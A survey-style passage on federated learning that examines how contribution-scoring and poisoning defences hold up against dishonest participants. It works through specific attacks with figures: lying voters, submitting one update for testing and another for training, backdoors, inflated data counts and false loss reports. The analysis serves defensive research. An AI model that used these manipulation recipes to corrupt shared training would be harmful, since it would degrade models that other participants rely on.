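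The filter would be harder to use on a language model, whose last layer is much larger. For CIFAR-10, the filter sends only 7,690 parameters, because the last layer has just ten outputs. A language model's last layer has an output for every word or word fragment in its vocabulary. Even the smallest version of GPT-2 has nearly 39 million parameters in that layer, about 5,000 times as many. The trial updates would be much larger, and privacy noise on so many parameters would obscure a batch's effect far more. The experiments with Scandinavian languages show that influence scores can work for a small language model, but those scores had no privacy noise added.

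### How stable are contribution scores?

Participants can lose access or payment because of a score, so it matters whether another run would give the same result. For scores based on the Shapley value, that depends partly on how the server averages the updates. Geimer, Fiz and State (2024), in *On the Volatility of Shapley-Based Contribution Metrics in Federated Learning*, compared several averaging rules and found that they led to unstable allocations of rewards among the same participants.

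Two years later, the same group proposed a remedy in *FEDRANDOM* (Geimer, Fiz Pontiveros and State, 2026), which treats each training run as one noisy measurement of a participant's true share of the credit. In every round, the server picks one of five averaging rules at random. It repeats the whole training 30 times and averages the shares. The comparison method runs eight different rules once each and averages the resulting shares.

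Tests of both methods covered 324 scenarios on four image datasets, with varying skew, numbers of local epochs and random seeds. Scores from random mixtures of rules had lower variance than the other method's scores in 94% of the scenarios, and the average standard deviation fell by a factor of at least four. For example, on CIFAR-10 with α = 1 and ten local epochs, it fell from 0.050 to 0.007, on a scale where all participants' shares add up to 1.

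Accuracy did not improve as much as consistency. Geimer and colleagues report that their method reduced the distance to the true shares by more than a third in half of the scenarios. In their table of averages, however, it did so in only 3 of 36 settings, and the distance grew slightly in 3 others. They also define a participant's true share by the size of its dataset, so a participant with thousands of mislabelled images counts as a large contributor. The experiment therefore cannot show whether more consistent scores are better at finding corruption.

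Computation is another obstacle, since 30 measurements take 30 complete trainings. Repeating a lazy influence trial takes much less computation, although each new trial and vote reveals more about private data.

Repetition also helps only with errors that change from one run to the next. Averaging several scores could reverse an honest participant's rejection if vote noise or an unlucky warm-up model caused it, but it makes the rejection more certain if the cause is that few testers share the participant's classes. The lazy influence results give the average number of honest participants rejected over eight runs, so it is unclear whether a second trial would accept the 22 who failed on CIFAR-100 or reject them again.

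## Does the filter hold against participants who try to defeat it?

The lazy influence filter assumes that all participants follow the protocol, even those with bad data. A participant who breaks the protocol can pass the test with one update and send another for training, build in a flaw that ordinary test data do not reveal, or lie when voting on other batches. With privacy noise at ε = 1, about 20 lying testers out of 99 can cancel the votes of the other 79.

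### What the filter assumes

Rokvic and colleagues write in their 2022 abstract that federated learning is open to "low-quality, corrupted, or even malicious data". Later in the paper, they assume that the participants and the server are "honest but curious", a cryptography term for parties who carry out every step correctly but try to learn what they can from the messages they receive.

Under this assumption, only the data can be malicious. A participant may falsify its labels, but it then trains on them as instructed, adds the required noise and votes truthfully on everyone else's batches. The experiments test an even weaker attack, using random labels that aren't designed to get past the filter. The main precaution against cheating is keeping the test data secret.

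Research on attacks usually assumes that malicious participants can do much more. Kritharakis and colleagues let a malicious participant return any list of numbers as its update. *On Evaluating the Poisoning Robustness of Federated Learning under Local Differential Privacy* (2025) studies systems in which participants add their own noise, and assumes the attacker can send any value that fits the format of a report. Under these assumptions, an attacker in the lazy influence filter can send any 7,690 numbers as a trial update and choose to vote either +1 or −1. A single report does not show whether the sender added noise or trained at all.

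### Passing with one update and training with another

The testers judge a trial update, but nothing requires the participant to send the same update for the server to average, so a participant can be honest in the trial and send a harmful update afterwards. If the server screens only newcomers, a participant who passes once is never screened again.

Even if the server scores participants in every round, a dishonest one could each time send a harmless trial update for scoring and a different update for averaging. The best remedy is to score the same update that the server will average, as Zeno and FLTrust do. The server could instead average the trial updates, but then only the model's last layer would learn, and the participants' privacy noise would enter the model.

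If participants tested full updates instead, each of the 100 would have to download the other 99 updates, about 34 gigabytes. The server could reduce this to 1.7 gigabytes by forwarding each update to only five random testers. But with vote noise at ε = 1, a batch that all five testers support would still have a 28% chance of a negative vote total.

An accepted participant can also gain weight in the average by exaggerating how much data it has. *Local Data Quantity-Aware Weighted Averaging for Federated Learning with Dishonest Clients* (2025) addresses this problem. In the first round of the bus example, the average was 17.5 minutes. If C had claimed 1,000 rides instead of 100, the average would have been 22.7 minutes.

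Payment schemes have a similar weakness when they value data separately from training. *Data Overvaluation Attack and Truthful Data Valuation* (Zheng, Cai and colleagues, 2025) considers a server that first trains a model on everyone's data, then asks clients to help train comparison models on parts of it. A client can use different data for the comparison models than for the real one. Suppose the real model is 80% accurate, and a comparison model trained honestly without one part of the client's data is 79.9% accurate. That part is worth 0.1 percentage points. If the client makes the comparison model worse, the missing part appears more valuable.

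In experiments by Zheng and colleagues, such misreporting raised a client's Shapley value by up to 210% and its leave-one-out value by four orders of magnitude. The second increase is probably so large because honest leave-one-out values are often close to zero. They propose a new measure, Truth-Shapley, under which a client does best by reporting truthfully. Lazy influence avoids this problem because it compares every trial with the server's current model, which a single contributor barely controls.

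### Harm that does not raise the test loss

A backdoor can make the model classify any image with a certain mark as a bird, yet hardly change the loss on ordinary images. Testers can therefore still vote for a batch that contains a few poisoned images among mostly useful ones. Larger test sets do not help if none of their images contains the mark. FedIF failed in a similar way when it gave high weights to participants with adversarial images.

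A test for each class has a better chance, because a backdoor may change the errors on a few classes without much effect on the average. Andreina, Marson and colleagues (2020), in *BaFFLe*, use this idea in a defence where participants vote on the merged model instead of on individual updates:

1. The server merges the updates and sends the new model to ten randomly chosen participants, along with the most recent models that passed.
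2. For each class, a participant measures two errors on its own data: how often the model misses examples of the class, and how often it wrongly assigns other examples to it.
3. The participant calculates how these errors changed from each model to the next. It votes to reject the new model if the latest change is an outlier compared with earlier ones.
4. The server discards the new model if enough participants, five by default, vote to reject it.

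The voters test the model that everyone will use rather than individual updates, so the method works with secure aggregation and prevents a participant from passing the test with one update and training with another.

Andreina and colleagues tested the defence on CIFAR-10 with a backdoor that made the model label cars in front of a striped background as birds. No voter had examples of this backdoor. On FEMNIST, a set of handwritten characters from 3,550 participants, the attack made the model mislabel an entire class. The table gives results when only participants voted. Each range covers three ways of dividing the data between the participants and the server.

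| Earlier models used for comparison | CIFAR-10: attacks missed | CIFAR-10: clean models rejected | FEMNIST: attacks missed | FEMNIST: clean models rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0–10% | 1–2% | 100% | 0% |
| 20 | 0% | 2–3% | 0% | 0% |
| 30 | 20–60% | 0–2% | 0–10% | 0% |

With 20 earlier models, the voters caught every attack. A server using only its own data did too, but it rejected 11–19% of clean CIFAR-10 models, so the participants' data clearly helped. However, each setting includes at most 15 attacks, and catching all 15 is compatible with a true miss rate of up to 18%.

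The defence's performance depends heavily on the number of earlier models, which an operator would find hard to choose. With ten earlier models on FEMNIST, the defence missed every attack and raised no false alarms, so an operator would have seen no sign of a problem.

The defence also did well against an attacker who knew how it worked and adjusted the poisoned model until it passed the defence's check on the attacker's own data. The participants missed 11% of these attacks under one division of the data and none under the other two. A server voting alone missed a third of them under two of the three divisions. The attacker cannot test the model on other participants' private data, so a variety of voters makes the attack harder to hide.

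When BaFFLe rejects a round, it discards the honest participants' updates too, and it does not identify the attacker. If ten of 100 participants are attackers and the server selects ten at random per round, about two-thirds of rounds include at least one attacker. Even if the voters catch every attack, most rounds of training are lost.

Testers in the lazy influence filter could instead vote on each class separately. With 50 test images and ten classes, each tester would cast ten votes per batch instead of one, and base each vote on only about five images. An image would affect only the vote on its own class, so single images would lose little privacy, but the privacy bound for the whole test set would become ten times as large. Nobody has tested whether a short trial of the last layer shows the side effects that BaFFLe relies on.

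### Testers who lie

At ε = 1, the privacy noise reduces an honest vote to 0.245 on average, but a liar can skip the noise and always send −1. If m of 99 testers lie and all the others approve of a batch, the expected total is

0.245 × (99 − m) − m

This reaches zero at m = 19.5, so 20 liars are enough to cancel the support of 79 honest testers. Liars can also remove the gap between clean and corrupted batches by voting against the clean ones and for the corrupted ones. Even fewer liars are needed if honest testers disagree, as they do when their data differ.

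| Privacy level (ε) | Average strength of an honest vote | Liars needed if all honest testers approve | Liars needed if 70% approve |
|---|---|---|---|
| No noise | 1 | 50 | 29 |
| 2 | 0.46 | 32 | 16 |
| 1 | 0.245 | 20 | 9 |
| 0.5 | 0.12 | 11 | 5 |

Fewer liars can still do damage, because the noise already puts some batches close to the threshold. With a threshold of zero, if every honest tester supports a batch, ten liars raise its chance of failing from 0.6% to about 10%.

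If the 30 participants with corrupted batches in the published experiments also lied, without adding privacy noise, and every honest tester judged correctly, a clean batch would get a total of 17 − 30 = −13 on average, and a corrupted batch would get −17 + 29 = +12. The server would reject most clean batches and accept most corrupted ones. If the honest testers added no privacy noise either, the same 30 liars could not reverse the result.

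Cheu, Smith and Ullman proved in *Manipulation Attacks in Local Differential Privacy* (2019) that this weakness is unavoidable when participants add their own noise and send their reports without further interaction. If m of n participants lie about their data but add the noise correctly, they can shift an average by about m/n. If they skip the noise and choose what to report, they can shift it by about m/(εn). The server has to magnify the weak honest signal to recover the true average, and this magnifies the false reports too. At the filter's ε = 1, a liar who skips the noise has about four times the influence of one who adds it.

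Adding testers does not solve this problem. It averages out the random noise, but liars all push in the same direction, so about a fifth of the testers is enough to defeat the filter, however many there are. Cheu and colleagues also found that manipulation can be worse when each report has many possible values, so a one-bit vote is a good choice by this measure.

A contributor can also gain by leaving out the noise, because its trial update then has an advantage over equally good updates from contributors who add it.

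### How to limit the liars

The server could weight testers by reliability. To measure it, the server could use its trusted images to make some trial updates from clean data and others from scrambled labels, mix them with the real updates, and check how each tester votes on them. Over 20 trial updates at ε = 1, an honest tester would be right 12 or 13 times on average, compared with zero for one who always votes the wrong way.

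A tester that lied only about a rival's batch, and otherwise answered truthfully and without noise, would be harder to catch because it would appear more reliable than any honest tester. The server should therefore not give extra weight to testers that are right more often than the noise should allow. A hospital with unusual patients may also fail the checks because its honest votes differ from the expected ones. Every check also reveals a little more about a tester's data.

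Cheu and colleagues suggest checking that the software on participants' devices adds the noise correctly. They also recommend cryptographic methods that achieve the accuracy of a trusted server without needing one. If testers used secure aggregation and added only a little noise to the total, it would again take about 50 liars to cancel unanimous support. The protocol would have to verify that each hidden vote is +1 or −1. However, the server would no longer have access to individual votes, so it could not weight them by reliability.

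BaFFLe adds no noise to its votes, but Andreina and colleagues estimate that it tolerates only about three liars among ten voters. Honest voters sometimes miss a backdoor, and in the worst cases only half of them noticed it. With three liars, that leaves three or four votes to reject the model, fewer than the five required by default. The server would need to lower that threshold, which would make it easier for liars to block clean models. Andreina and colleagues calculated this estimate and did not test it with lying voters.

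If the server does all the testing, there are no votes to falsify, but the server must be trustworthy and have suitable test data.

### False reports of loss and contribution

Some defences rely on the training loss that participants report. In *Robust Federated Learning for Malicious Clients using Loss Trend Deviation Detection*, Bhaskar, Minimol and Binu (2026) have the server track how much each participant's reported loss changes between rounds. If the loss jumps suddenly, or barely changes while still high, the server lowers that participant's weight for several rounds, so an attacker can't regain full influence by behaving well for one round.

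In Bhaskar and colleagues' test with digits, one of five participants reported false losses. Final accuracy was 84% with the filter and 41% with plain averaging. But plain averaging ignores reported losses, so false reports alone cannot explain the 41%. The paper describes no other attack, so it is unclear how much of the improvement comes from detecting false reports. A participant could also try to defeat the filter by reporting a smooth, plausible series of false losses. Bhaskar and colleagues leave cooperating attackers to future work.

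Reported losses are safer to use in combination with something the server can observe. *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Learnable Aggregation Weights* (2025) tests a method that also considers the direction of the updates. Of 200 participants with very different data, 40% sent harmful updates and reported losses up to one standard deviation below the honest average. Slightly under-reporting losses could temporarily offset the penalty for a bad update direction, but the attackers' aggregation weights eventually fell to zero.

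Participants can also manipulate contribution scores through the updates they send. *On the Fragility of Contribution Evaluation in Federated Learning* (Pejo, Biczok and colleagues, 2025) presents one attack that raises the attacker's own score and another that lowers a chosen rival's. Both worked across various scenarios. The attackers want a larger share of the reward, so they try to leave the model's performance largely intact. A falling test loss therefore does not show that nobody has manipulated the scores. Pejo and colleagues also found that robust averaging rules can change the scores substantially even without an attacker. In the lazy influence filter, a competitor could harm a rival much more easily by voting against the rival's batch.

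### Defences that use no test loss

A server without test data can look for signs of quality in the updates. Ukaye, Abdu-Aguye and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Free Contribution Estimation in Federated Learning using Gradient von Neumann Entropy*, measure how evenly an update to the last layer is spread over different directions. If M is the matrix of changes, with one row per class, the score is

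S = −Σ p_j log p_j

where the p_j are the eigenvalues of MMᵀ, scaled to add up to 1. A participant with many classes changes the layer in more directions and gets a higher score. On CIFAR-10, the correlation between participants' scores and the accuracy of models trained on their data alone was between 0.72 and 0.97. On FEMNIST it was only 0.35. The main experiments had no attackers, so they do not show at what fraction the method fails. Breadth is also different from correctness, and a batch with wrong labels in every class might still get a high score.

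*Compression Footprints as Security Signals for Model-Poisoning Defense in Federated Learning* (Shome and Eiers, 2026) introduces CRAFT, a method that compresses each update, restores it, and measures what changed. Honest updates tend to change in similar ways, while many falsified ones change differently. CRAFT finds the most compact group that contains more than half of the participants and gives less weight to updates far from it. With 9 attackers among 25 participants, it had the highest accuracy in 7 of 18 settings and was within 1.7 points of the best method in the others.

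CRAFT needs an honest majority, because attackers who make up more than half of participants could form the compact group themselves. Its protection weakens before that point. On CIFAR-10, under an attack that reverses the direction of honest updates, the attackers' share of the total weight was 0.029% when they made up 32% of participants, 0.62% at 40% and 1.36% at 44%. Shome and Eiers designed the method for IID data and excluded backdoors. When they increased the skew of the data by lowering α from 1 to 0.3, the attackers' share under another attack rose from 0.28% to 1.21%. That is still very low, but the lazy influence experiments use a stronger skew of α = 0.1.

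*FedGuard* (Jiang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) avoids the need for an honest majority by giving every participant the same small set of clean examples to include in training. An honestly trained model should be confident about these examples, while a falsified one usually is not. The server learns to tell the two apart using simulated honest and malicious models. In experiments where 90% of participants were malicious and each round included seven kinds of attack, the method outperformed other defences.

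Jiang and colleagues state that defences with trusted data work when up to about 60% of participants are malicious, although FLTrust withstood 90% in its own digit experiments. FedGuard also needs clean data at the server, so a federation without any cannot use it. The check covers only the shared examples, and a participant who trains on them normally could still add a backdoor that affects other images.
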